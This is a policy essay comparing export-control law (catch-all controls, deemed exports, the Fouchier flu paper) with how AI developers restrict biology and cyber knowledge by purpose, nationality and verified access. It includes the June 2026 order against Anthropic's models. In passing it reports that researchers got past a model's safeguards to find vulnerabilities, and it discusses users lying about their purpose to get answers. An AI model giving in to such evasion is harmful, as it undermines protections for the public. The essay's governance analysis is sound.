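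BIS's *"Know Your Customer" Guidance and Red Flags* lists more than two dozen warning signs, or red flags, that should make an exporter suspicious, such as a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers or a customer wanting a product without knowing what it can do. If there are no red flags, the exporter generally has no duty to investigate and can rely on what the customer says. If there is one, the exporter must ask about the use, the user and the destination. The sale can go ahead if the explanation is satisfactory. Otherwise the exporter should drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS, because going ahead could count as acting with knowledge.

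Exporters cannot protect themselves by staying ignorant. BIS calls this "self-blinding" and gives the example of a company that tells its sales staff to keep customers from discussing how they will use the product. Such a policy usually hurts the company if BIS takes action against it.

BIS can also notify an exporter that a particular sale or customer needs a licence because the risk of weapons use is unacceptable. Nilsson explains that companies had asked for this help because they did not know which customers worried the government. A notice to one named company is called an is-informed letter, and Anthropic has received one. But the absence of a notice does not excuse an exporter who knows of a forbidden use.

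Officials decide each application individually. They consider the intended use, how much the item would contribute to a weapon, the importing country's record and any assurances from the buyer. If they conclude that the export would contribute materially to chemical or biological weapons, they must refuse the licence.

### The European rule and an example

Article 4 of *Regulation (EU) 2021/821 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) covers chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, missiles that can deliver them, and certain military uses. An exporter's obligations under it depend on how much the exporter knows, and it lets each member state decide whether suspicion is enough to require a licence.

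| What the exporter has | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| No warning sign | May generally rely on the customer's word | No licence required under Article 4 |
| Grounds for suspicion | Must inquire, and should not proceed if doubts remain | Licence required only where national law says so |
| Knowledge of a forbidden use | Licence required | Must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence |
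| Notice from the authority | Licence required | Licence required |

Suppose an American company sells laboratory incubators, which are cabinets that keep samples at a steady temperature, and no control list includes them. A foreign hospital orders two for its diagnostic laboratory and asks for installation and training. The order fits the hospital's work, so the company can ship the incubators without a licence or further questions, provided no other restriction applies to the country or the customer.

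A new trading company then orders forty incubators. It has no laboratory, offers cash, declines installation and gives a freight forwarder's warehouse as the final destination. The seller must now ask who will use the incubators and for what. If the company shows orders from several hospitals and the hospitals confirm them, the seller can go ahead. If the answers are evasive, the seller should cancel the sale or apply for a licence.

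Whether a European seller with the same unanswered questions would need a licence depends on the country. Sweden would require one if the facts gave grounds for suspecting a weapons use, while Germany would not require one on suspicion alone. The incubator is the same in every case, so a ban on exporting incubators would also have stopped the hospital from getting one.

### Licences, refusals and uneven use

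The Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026) lists 16 of the 27 member states as applying the suspicion test, though Belgium does so only in Flanders and Wallonia. Germany, France, Spain, the Netherlands and Poland are among the states that do not apply it. The European Commission's *Comprehensive data sets related to export controls of dual-use items* (2026) gives the number of licences each country issued in 2024, and the table shows six of these countries.

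| Country | Suspicion test | Licences for unlisted items | Ordinary individual licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech Republic | Yes | 48 | 526 |
| Latvia | Yes | 22 | 94 |
| Austria | Yes | 0 | 529 |
| Poland | No | 16 | 199 |
| France | No | 13 | 2,952 |
| Germany | No | 0 | 5,924 |

The national figures for unlisted items add up to 161 licences worth about €263 million, compared with 18,549 ordinary individual licences. Spain and Luxembourg supplied no figures for unlisted items. Countries with the suspicion test issued 112 of the 161, but excluding the Czech Republic, countries with and without the test issued about the same number per country. The wording of the law therefore explains little of the variation, which may depend more on what a country makes, where it sells and how readily its officials send notices.

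Some of the variation may come from inconsistent decisions. The law firm Noerr, in *The Commission's Report on the Implementation of the Recast Dual-Use Regulation*, complains that national authorities distort competition and undermine the controls by handling comparable applications differently. A buyer refused in one country has a reason to try another. The Commission has since begun evaluating the whole regulation, as it announced in *Report highlights EU's continued efforts* (2026).

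Figures on refusals and violations cover listed and unlisted goods together. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) counts 487 refusals in 2024, worth 0.01% of the Union's exports of goods. Reported infringements rose from 192 in 2023 to 270 in 2024, and penalties from 122 to 144. The rise in infringements could mean that more exporters broke the rules or that authorities caught more of those who did. These figures don't measure how many weapons programmes failed to get equipment they wanted.

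They also leave out lawful sales that exporters turn down. A company that cannot tell whether its doubts amount to knowledge may refuse the customer, and then no authority records a licence or a denial. The American firm that would not sell magnets to a Canadian satellite company did so under a list-based control, and a vague standard gives exporters even more reason for caution. Nilsson concedes that the knowledge test is "challenging for exporters" and has at times been a burden. How much lawful trade it deters is unknown.

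Technical assistance is the part of export control closest to what an AI model provides. The regulation can require a licence for assistance with listed goods when the provider knows of a forbidden use, but it exempts public information and basic scientific research. The European countries that supplied figures reported only one licence for technical assistance in 2024, worth €11,000. The record of catch-all controls is therefore almost entirely about equipment and gives little indication of how well they would work for knowledge.

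### Purpose in a conversation

A model can apply a similar test by answering questions about a related subject by default and refusing when the conversation indicates a forbidden purpose. It can ask what the work is for and look for red flags, such as a teacher who claims to be planning a lesson but wants help with a failing experiment on a dangerous pathogen. Leading models have some ability to detect a forbidden purpose, since three of them refused every attempt at a task in *ABC-Bench* whose wording concealed a harmful one.

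OpenAI's published rules, the Model Spec, have combined restriction by subject with restriction by purpose. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, lists "informational hazards" among restricted content and mentions a separate rule against facilitating illicit behaviour. The first resembles a control list, and the second a catch-all, because it can apply to otherwise ordinary information. According to OpenAI's later announcement *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), models should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of what people value, within firm boundaries that the company sets. This is close to BIS's position that an exporter can rely on a customer's word unless something looks wrong.

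Judging purpose could give a developer too much power over its users. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI argues that it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if its models chose which instructions to obey according to the company's view of what is good for society. Export law limits this problem by naming a few forbidden uses. The seller of an incubator has to consider whether it might go to a weapons programme, but not whether the buyer's research is worthwhile. A developer could likewise have its models consider only whether a request might serve one of a few forbidden uses.

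Anthropic restricts advanced biology more by subject than by purpose, since it refers biomedical organisations to a verification programme instead of letting them unlock answers by explaining their work. Purpose does play a part in its restrictions on everyday biology, because its revised classifier rules exempt harmless uses.

### What a stated purpose is worth

Exporters, like AI models, often rely on what the customer tells them, but a buyer who lies to an exporter risks much more than a user who lies to a model. American rules prohibit misrepresentation in licence applications and export documents, and a physical order leaves a record of the buyer's name, payment and address. If a model rejects one explanation, the user can try another a minute later.

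The value of a statement depends on who makes it:

new odds of a forbidden purpose = old odds × (share of malicious users who show the sign ÷ share of honest users who show it)

Suppose that one in 10,000 people who ask about a sensitive method is malicious. If half of the malicious users and half of the honest ones say that they develop vaccines, the ratio of the two rates is 1, and the statement doesn't help the model tell the groups apart. If a warning sign appears with half of the malicious users but only 1% of the honest ones, the ratio is 50, and the chance that a user who shows the sign is malicious rises to about one in 200. If the model refused everyone who showed the sign, about 199 of every 200 people it refused would be honest.

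These figures are invented, but they show why it makes sense for exporters to inquire before they refuse. An exporter who asks questions can get documents and a telephone number to call, while a model that asks usually gets only another statement it cannot check. Honest users rarely admit to a harmful purpose, except in jokes and fiction. A user's stated purpose is therefore a much better reason to withhold an answer than to give one.

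Mistakes are harder to correct with a model than with physical goods, because a model answers in seconds and the developer cannot take the answer back. The White House could stop the Iraqi furnaces because they were still in crates weeks or months after the order. Exporters who email software or technical drawings have the same problem as developers, but they usually have far fewer customers and can consult an official first.

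A developer has an advantage over an exporter because it can compare everything an account has asked, whereas the incubator company sees its own orders but may know nothing about the buyer's other purchases. A series of harmless-looking questions may reveal a project that no single question would, which addresses part of the assembly problem. The warning against self-blinding also applies here, since a developer that ignored uploaded files and account histories would be discarding evidence that is harder to fake than a stated purpose.

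This advantage has limits. Anthropic normally keeps Fable conversations for 30 days, which may be too short to reveal a project that lasts months. A user can also open several accounts or divide the questions among several companies' models. European authorities face the same problem with buyers who try one country after another, and they share information about refused exports. Developers could exchange warnings about suspicious accounts, but this would reduce privacy, and one company's mistake could cut a legitimate researcher off from every major model.

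### Where purpose can replace a subject ban

Catch-all controls supplement the list of controlled items. They can restrict an unlisted item when the purpose is bad, but a listed pathogen requires a licence even when the purpose is good. A developer that followed this pattern would refuse to give the core hazardous information whatever the user said, and would share related knowledge unless something in the conversation or the account pointed to a forbidden use.

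Restriction by purpose would work best for knowledge that shares a general method with the core dangerous topic, because someone who wants to use the method for harm will often have to mention a dangerous target eventually. The model will miss some malicious users, but they gain little if they still have much difficult work to do.

Restriction by purpose would fail for steps that legitimate and malicious users have in common, such as growing a virus, especially where a model gives substantial uplift. An attacker has every reason to hide their purpose and can give the same explanation as a vaccine maker. For influenza, a developer could rely on purpose to allow questions about disease surveillance and the outlines of vaccine production, which a wide boundary blocks. For laboratory methods of rebuilding or altering the virus, the developer would have to withhold the practical detail or check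 who is asking.

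## Deemed exports and restriction by nationality

Export officials have long had to consider who is receiving information, and American rules do this mainly by nationality. A company may be free to explain a production method to an American engineer but need a licence to explain it to a Chinese colleague in the same US office. The rules treat that conversation as an export to China and call it a deemed export. In June 2026 the US government applied the same idea to two AI models, and their developer eventually switched them off for everyone.

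### How the rule works

A university or company has to answer six questions to find out whether it needs a licence:

1. Do the export regulations cover the information at all?
2. Is it controlled technology or source code? Technology here means information needed to develop, produce or use an item.
3. Would the person receive it in a way that counts as a release?
4. Is the recipient a foreign person?
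5. Which country does the recipient count as belonging to?
6. Would sending the same information to that country require a licence?

A conversation or an inspection can be a release, even if no document changes hands. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) also counted the use abroad of personal knowledge or technical experience gained in the United States, but BIS dropped that part in 2016. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the agency also explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, because the person has to learn the controlled information. A visitor could therefore receive controlled information by studying a restricted machine's drawings, but not by just walking past the machine.

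The Bureau of Industry and Security's deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer runs. A foreign student in Boston can run a controlled program without a licence but may need one to read its source code.

Tourists, students, visiting scholars and diplomats count as foreign persons. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, the rule exempts permanent residents of the United States, naturalized citizens, and protected persons such as refugees. For everyone else, the bureau generally goes by the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence. An engineer who was born an Iranian citizen and later became a Canadian one counts as Canadian. The munitions rules are stricter. According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, they treat a release to this engineer as an export to every country where the engineer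 has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residence, so Iran would count too.

The most recent nationality gives a rough idea of where someone's ties now lie, and the full history of where they might still have obligations, but neither method measures what the person intends to do with the information. Employers can apply both easily because they have already seen their staff's passports and visas, and for several types of work visa they must state on the application whether the job requires an export licence.

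### Published information and fundamental research

The regulations don't cover most university science, because they exclude published information and the results of fundamental research. They define fundamental research, which can include applied research, as work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national security reasons.

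If a laboratory studies how flu viruses spread and intends to publish everything, a student of any nationality can learn the results. If the laboratory gives its sponsor a veto over publication, it loses the exemption, although the sponsor may still check a manuscript for its own confidential information. The exemption covers only what the research produces, so a company's secret production method remains controlled when a university uses it in a project.

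This boundary depends on whether researchers mean to publish a result much more than on how dangerous it is, so an alarming result they plan to publish is exempt, while a fairly harmless one that a company keeps secret can need a licence. But the test is easy to apply, because a university can read its contracts instead of predicting what someone might do with each result.

The exemption grew out of a Cold War dispute. American defence officials feared that the Soviet Union was collecting military technology from open science, and in August 1982 their objections led to the withdrawal of about a hundred papers from an optical engineering conference in San Diego. The National Academy of Sciences had meanwhile set up a panel under Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell University, to examine the problem. In its report, *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982),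 the panel agreed that the Soviet Union was acquiring a great deal of American technology, but found that very little of it came from universities and open scientific exchange.

The panel argued for strict control of a few narrow areas and openness everywhere else. In its view, the government should restrict university research only if the technology met all of these conditions:

- It is developing quickly, with little time between basic science and application.
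- It has direct military uses, or it is dual-use and involves production techniques.
- It would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States is the only source, or the other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

For a small grey area, the panel accepted milder measures written into research contracts, such as keeping nationals of certain countries off a project or letting the sponsor see a manuscript before publication.

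The last condition is a version of the uplift test. Much of what a model can tell people about virology would not meet it, because journals around the world have already published the facts, but a model's help with a failed experiment might.

President Reagan's government made the argument for openness into policy in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). Under the directive, the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control over federally funded research at universities and laboratories, the government should classify the work. To restrict a project, officials therefore have to decide that it is secret, ideally before it begins, instead of placing loose conditions on work that is formally open.

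The directive allows restrictions set by statute, so it does not override export control law. It also leaves a large gap between classified and open research, with no obvious place for results that were never classified but are too dangerous to publish in full. Some of the most worrying biology falls into this gap.

### The proposal to count country of birth

In March 2004 the Commerce Department's inspector general concluded that the deemed-export rule might not stop sensitive technology from reaching foreign nationals in the United States. The regulations defined the "use" of equipment as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul *and* refurbishing. Under this definition, a foreign student who learned only how to operate a controlled instrument had not received the technology for its use. The inspector general proposed, among other changes, replacing "and" with "or", so that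 instructions for any one of these activities could require a licence.

Another proposal was to use a person's country of birth instead of their latest citizenship or residence. The Iranian-born Canadian engineer would then have counted as Iranian, despite leaving Iran as a baby. The inspector general worried that someone could become a citizen of another country while remaining loyal to their old one.

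BIS asked for comments in March 2005 and received more than 300, many of them from universities. The universities objected that they would have to list every controlled instrument on campus and check every foreign student who might touch one. Many of these instruments were standard equipment that the same students could have used in their home countries. The change would also have undermined the research exemption, because a student could know all the results of an experiment but need a licence to operate the machine that produced them. The universities also thought it unfair to judge people by their country of birth, which they could not change, and feared that talented scientists would go elsewhere.

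The universities had an interest in avoiding paperwork, but their point about the instruments is strong. The proposal would have moved the control from knowledge of how to build or fully maintain sensitive equipment to knowledge of how to switch it on and take a measurement. This is a clear case of related knowledge, and laboratories use far more of it than of the knowledge already controlled.

BIS withdrew both proposals in May 2006. It kept the "and" and the test of most recent nationality, and set up an outside group, the Deemed Export Advisory Committee, to review the whole rule. The committee, led by Norman Augustine, a former head of the defence company Lockheed Martin, reported in December 2007 that the rule no longer served its purpose effectively, partly because much advanced technology was available outside the United States. Like Corson's panel 25 years earlier, it recommended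 stronger protection for fewer technologies, with outside scientists and engineers reviewing the list.

The committee only partly agreed with the universities. It thought that a person's most recent nationality was too crude a measure, and suggested that officials also consider where people were born, where they had lived and what they had done. It also proposed a category of trusted organisations that could share technology among their own staff with fewer licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security still uses the most recent nationality. Assessing each person more fully would probably be more accurate, but it would take longer and require much more private information.

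### The Dutch licence for a flu paper

The Dutch dispute over Ron Fouchier's H5N1 paper concerned the European version of the same exemption. His group had altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, the animals usually used to model human flu. Fouchier applied for the export licence under protest, received it in April 2012 and published the paper in the American journal *Science* in June.

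The European rules exempted basic scientific research, defined as work that aims mainly at new knowledge of fundamental principles and not primarily at a specific practical goal. The district court in Haarlem, which ruled against his employer in 2013, thought that finding out how the virus could become airborne was a specific practical goal. The court also thought that the paper fell outside the exemption for public information because the group's choices and results were new, even though its techniques were known. This is close to the American reasoning about classification by compilation.

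The appeal court in Amsterdam annulled this judgment in 2015, but only on procedural grounds. The Dutch government could therefore continue to require licences for similar papers, and scientists still had no binding answer on when they needed one.

An American laboratory that did the same work and intended to publish it would probably not have needed an export licence, because the American exemption includes applied research. The American government's biosecurity advisory board had recommended in December 2011 that the journal leave the details out of this paper, but it dropped that recommendation for a revised version in March 2012.

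The Dutch licence had little effect on who learned what. Once *Science* printed the paper, readers of every nationality could see it, so the government could only allow everyone to read it or nobody. Control by destination does not work for something meant to be read worldwide. The licence did give the government a chance to stop publication, which may have been its purpose, but a general review of dangerous research would have done that more directly.

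### The order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an is-informed letter, a company-specific notice under the catch-all controls. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required a licence to export or transfer either model, including to any foreign person worldwide. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

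A cybersecurity concern, rather than a biological one, prompted the directive. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that Amazon researchers had got past some of the model's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic later found that every other model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration, which suggests that the technique gave attackers no new ability. The company had an obvious interest in that finding, but the government published no evidence against it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

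The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all users, including Americans. Its other models remained available.

| Period in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | Public | Selected partners |
| 12–26 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26–30 June | Nobody | Approved American organisations |
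| From 1 July | Public worldwide | Approved American organisations, with wider access under discussion |

Biologists lost almost nothing on biology questions, because Fable 5 was already passing nearly all of them to Opus 4.8, which stayed online. Programmers and businesses lost much more. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Greenberg Traurig warned companies that the order could affect them even if no foreign employee ever opened Claude. A sales platform or coding tool might send requests to the model automatically, giving a foreign contractor who used the tool indirect access. To keep a model running under such an order, a developer would therefore have to know the nationalities of both its customers and their staff.

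On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. The letter did not exempt Fable 5. The less restricted Mythos 5 became available again first because its users were a short list of known organisations, while Fable 5, the public version with stronger safeguards, remained unavailable.

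The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The restriction by nationality therefore ended partly through a wider restriction by subject, which affects all programmers, including Americans.

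The order may also have done harm abroad. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power to shut off access a "kill switch" and saw it as another reason for Europe to develop its own AI. Foreign satellite buyers reacted similarly to American controls by looking for products without American parts. But the order lasted less than three weeks, and it is too early to know how many customers will act on fears of losing access.

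### Whether using a model remotely is an export

The order was lawful as a deemed-export control only if the models counted as controlled technology and letting a foreign person use them counted as a release, and lawyers doubted both.

Export law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item. The letter did not identify the item for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was necessary. Mayer Brown also points out that the Commerce Department had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. A January 2025 rule would have put some model weights on the control list, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May.

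The argument about release matters more to AI developers, because nearly all their customers use models remotely. A person who asks Claude a question receives an answer but never sees the weights, architecture or code. BIS told companies in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software in the cloud is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. At the end of June 2026, Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacked this power, but it is at most weak evidence, since legislators also pass laws to settle doubts about whether a power already exists.

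According to Harvard Law Review, the government could reply that access to a model amounts to a release if enough answers can reproduce much of the model's ability. Someone can ask a model a huge number of questions and train another model on the answers, a process called distillation. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this to Claude.

The essay answers this with the example of object code. Engineers can sometimes recover source code from object code with a lot of effort, yet BIS exempts object code from the deemed-export rule. If the possibility of laborious extraction does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why a conversation with a model should count as one. The comparison is imperfect because BIS may have exempted object code for practical reasons that don't apply to AI. Even so, distillation needs a very large number of answers, so it would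 be a better reason to limit how much one customer can ask than to bar a foreign student from asking anything.

The essay also suggests that Fable 5 might be exempt from control as published software, since so many people could use it. This is hard to reconcile with the essay's main argument, because Anthropic has hardly published the model if users never receive it.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein raised the possibility that individual answers are controlled technology, which is a more promising theory for the government. If a model gave a foreign person unpublished information necessary to produce a listed item, the answer would be the release, and the model's status would not matter. The June letter did not rely on this theory. It named the models and did not mention particular answers.

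The theory would suit biology better than it suited the June case, because the control list already names pathogens and the technology for producing them. It would also be much narrower, leaving the rest of the model available to everyone. But a developer would have to determine, within seconds, the user's nationality and whether an answer contained controlled technology. It would also have to know whether an answer assembled from published papers still counts as published. The Haarlem court's view of Fouchier's paper suggests that a new combination of published material might not count.

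The letter's other legal ground was a military intelligence rule that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for this concern, but it found no precedent for applying the rule to every foreign person.

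Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, challenged the order in court on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion, an American legal software company, had built its platform on Fable 5 and argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and other laws. Legion has employees in Canada. It asked the federal court in Washington to cancel the order, and The Next Web (2026) adds that Legion planned to seek an injunction against enforcement.

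The court never ruled on these arguments. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion, confirms that Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access. Shutzer, a lawyer at the firm, said that other companies building on American AI still face the same threat of disruption. The disputes over the hydrogen bomb article, Bernstein's encryption code and Fouchier's paper also ended without a lasting decision on the main question. Governments can therefore use a doubtful power over information for weeks or years, then withdraw before a court defines its limits.

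### When a restriction misses its target

The June order arose from fear of the military intelligence services of a few countries. The restriction widened in two steps, each time because the smaller group was harder to identify. Intelligence officers can hide behind false names or front companies, so the government applied the order to every foreign person, since nationality is at least a matter of record. Anthropic did not have those records, so the order affected every user.

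If a developer cannot identify the people a restriction targets, it must either restrict everyone or let some of those people through. Anthropic could have asked users to declare their nationality and let the Americans continue, but a foreign intelligence officer would have lied. It could have blocked foreign internet addresses, but an address shows roughly where a computer is, not its owner's citizenship, so the block would have cut off an American in Toronto and admitted a Canadian in Boston. With a legal order in force, the company had good reason to exclude too many people rather than too few.

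Speed made the problem worse. With several months' notice, Anthropic might have collected identity documents, as banks do, from users who wanted to keep the model. Many would have refused or lacked suitable papers, but the burden would have been smaller than that of a complete shutdown. The order therefore does not prove that restricting AI models by nationality is impossible, because the government demanded it at once from a service that had never checked its users' nationality.

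Checking users' nationality might not be worthwhile, especially in biology. It would help somewhat against a foreign state's weapons programme, though such a programme can recruit citizens of friendly countries. It would help much less against individuals and small groups. Larry Wayne Harris, who obtained plague bacteria by deception in 1995, was an American, so a nationality rule would have let him ask a model anything, while turning away a Canadian vaccine researcher. The anthrax spores in the letters of 2001 presumably came from an American federal laboratory.

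The government moved away from nationality when it began to relax the order. The exemption of 26 June covered employees of approved organisations, including foreign employees. Augustine's committee had suggested a similar approach in 2007, based on trusted organisations. An employer knows its staff and can take responsibility for them, and an AI developer can check a few hundred employers far more easily than the citizenship of hundreds of millions of users.

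## Verified access for researchers

A developer that can rely on employers to vouch for their scientists doesn't need to set the same boundary for everyone. It can keep broad restrictions on the public version of a model and offer verified access, which means wider permissions for users whose identity and work it has checked. A virologist could then get help with a failing experiment that the model would refuse to give an anonymous user. BioTIER's middle set of questions, which models should answer only for verified researchers, depends on an arrangement like this.

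A wide restriction without verified access hinders every legitimate user who asks about the subject. If researchers can apply for verification, the restriction continues to hinder only those who need the subject and cannot get verified, while the rest lose only the time they spend applying and waiting. How wide the public restriction can reasonably be therefore depends partly on who can get verified and how quickly.

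### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it gave the less restricted Mythos 5 to "a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers", but not yet to biologists. On 27 August Anthropic announced that it had enrolled the first participants, without saying how many, in a programme for life scientists that it was setting up with the US government. In September the trade magazine R&D World described this Life Sciences Verification Program as invitation-only and open to selected American organisations. By November researchers could apply, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

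Participants can use Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that are more permissive for biology. The inclusion of Opus matters because it scored close to Mythos in a test of designing new proteins that bind to a target. Anthropic reports 85.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 82.6% for Opus 5.5 without safeguards. For this kind of work, a laboratory would gain much more from looser safeguards than from the stronger model.

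Anthropic describes the biology safeguards under the programme as designed for professional research and development, and leaves every other safeguard in place. For example, a verified virologist who asks for help breaking into a computer faces the same restrictions as any member of the public.

Anthropic keeps Mythos conversations for 30 days by default, as it does with Fable. It is also introducing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that keeps the conversations in the customer's own storage and runs automated checks on them there. If a conversation needs human review, the customer does it by default, rather than Anthropic.

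A developer can check both a scientist's post and their project. Anthropic checks the post in one of its other schemes for scientists and the project in another. Only a principal investigator (the scientist who leads a laboratory) or an equivalent at an academic or nonprofit institution can register for its discounted team subscriptions, and applications for its free research credits go through a biosecurity assessment. A programme that opens up restricted biology needs both checks.

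### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI offers life scientists several forms of access. One gives vetted organisations wider use of its ordinary models, and the others cover GPT-Rosalind, its most capable model for life science research, launched as a preview in April 2026. The table draws on OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* and *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, and Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026).

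| Route | Who may apply | What OpenAI considers | What becomes available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations | The organisation and its proposed uses | Ordinary models, for legitimate biological work |
| GPT-Rosalind for businesses | Organisations with an Enterprise or Business agreement | Legitimate research, benefit to health, security and governance | GPT-Rosalind, for approved users |
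| Rosalind Academic Plan | Laboratories at US universities | Separate eligibility and verification rules | GPT-Rosalind |
| Rosalind Biodefense Program | Researchers, public health teams and others with defensive projects | How the project would make society more resilient | Free use of GPT-Rosalind through the developer interface |

Only users approved by OpenAI can access GPT-Rosalind, so buying a subscription or joining an approved organisation's workspace is not enough. This is stricter than letting an employer decide which of its staff should have the model.

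In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work. It offers verified customers "a less restricted version" of its services, so some restrictions still apply to them. OpenAI considers customers' biosafety and security controls before granting access.

Neither company seems to have published how many people it has admitted or turned away, so outsiders cannot tell whether these programmes serve most of the biologists who need them or a few dozen favoured laboratories.

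### Different classifiers or different models

Anthropic uses one set of weights and changes the safeguards according to the user. This needs no extra training run and lets Anthropic fit the permissions to the customer. For a vaccine company, for example, it could lift the restrictions on virology but keep those on toxicology. Anthropic already varies permissions in its sister programme for computer security. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the programme now has three tiers, and security teams apply for the one that suits their work.

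The public version of the model still contains the same knowledge as the verified version, so someone who gets past the public classifier gets the same help as a verified scientist without the checks. Verification therefore doesn't reduce the need for a robust public classifier.

The alternative is to train the model with removable modules, so that the public version lacks knowledge of a subject and the verified version keeps it. An attacker who got past the public version's classifier would then gain much less. But researchers have tried this only on fairly small models, and the developer would have to run two versions, which is wasteful if few customers use the verified one.

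OpenAI offers a separate life science model, but this only partly keeps dangerous ability out of its public models. It also has a verification route for those models, so it evidently thinks that they too know enough biology to need restricting.

A developer could combine the two methods by removing the most dangerous subject from the public version and using classifiers to restrict related knowledge. Removal suits material that no anonymous user needs, while classifiers suit subjects where the developer expects to move the boundary later.

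### Who is left out

Both companies mainly vet organisations. An independent researcher has no employer to vouch for them, and a student needs a supervisor who is willing to apply. Anthropic said in September that individuals could also qualify for its programmes, but in November it described access as going to "a set of vetted organizations".

Scientists outside the United States have had fewer ways to get access. A university laboratory in Kenya cannot use OpenAI's academic plan, so its institution would need a business agreement before it could request GPT-Rosalind. Anthropic admitted only American organisations at first, though it said it was working with the government to include foreign ones. In August it offered scientists around the world 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions. These reduce the price, which matters in poorer countries, but biologists and chemists who took them were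 still limited to Opus models for their professional work.

Small firms may struggle to meet the requirement for strong security and governance. A large drug company already employs people who write such policies, whereas a start-up with four scientists may need the model just as much but have no written policies to show. The American satellite controls also burdened small suppliers most. The difficulty for small firms seeking model access is an inference from the entry rules, since nobody appears to have measured how many small firms or foreign laboratories applied and failed.

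Developers could verify individuals directly, but this would reduce their privacy. The technology site Techzine reported in June that identity checks for Claude's consumer users could give Anthropic a scan of an official document, a photo or video, and a template of the person's face. Business customers were exempt. An independent biologist might therefore have to hand over more personal data than a company employee does. The documents would prove only the biologist's identity, so the developer would still have to judge the research.

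Delays in access are easier to document. Eleven weeks after the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic announced that it had enrolled its first life scientists. Most others could not apply until later, and in the meantime they had only the Opus models.

Early access to the better model can be valuable in drug design, where the first company to find a promising molecule may get the patent. How much patients benefit is uncertain. Axios reported in April that only a few drugs discovered or designed by AI had entered clinical trials, and that none designed entirely by AI had completed the final phase.

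Anthropic also has its own interest in who gets access. Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) reports that the company has begun laboratory work as part of a drug programme, so it is developing drugs while deciding which other drug developers may use its best biology model. There is no sign that it has turned away a rival, but a rejected company would find it hard to know why. Published criteria, a deadline for decisions and an appeal to someone outside the company would make favouritism harder and help honest applicants prepare.

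### Insiders and stolen accounts

The anthrax letters of 2001 bear on whether working at a reputable institution guarantees a researcher's good intentions. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, had sent them. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the evidence, and a National Academies committee found in 2011 that the science alone could not prove where the spores came from.

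If the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins mailed the 2001 anthrax letters, any programme that checks employers and projects would have admitted him. He had worked for the Army for two decades and was helping to develop anthrax vaccines. He also assisted the investigation early on.

However, a model would have added little to what he could already do, because he was an expert and had the bacteria. The insider who would gain most from verified access has good laboratory skills but lacks specialist judgement about a dangerous organism, as a scientist from a neighbouring field might. This is a reason to tie permissions to a project. Somebody who studies viruses of tomato plants doesn't need a model's help with viruses that infect people, even if they work at a respected university.

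The Ivins case also shows a limit of monitoring. The building's entry records captured the hours he spent alone at night in the high-containment laboratory shortly before the mailings, but investigators pointed to those unusual hours as evidence only after people had died. A developer that stores conversations for 30 days has the same problem unless someone reviews them in time.

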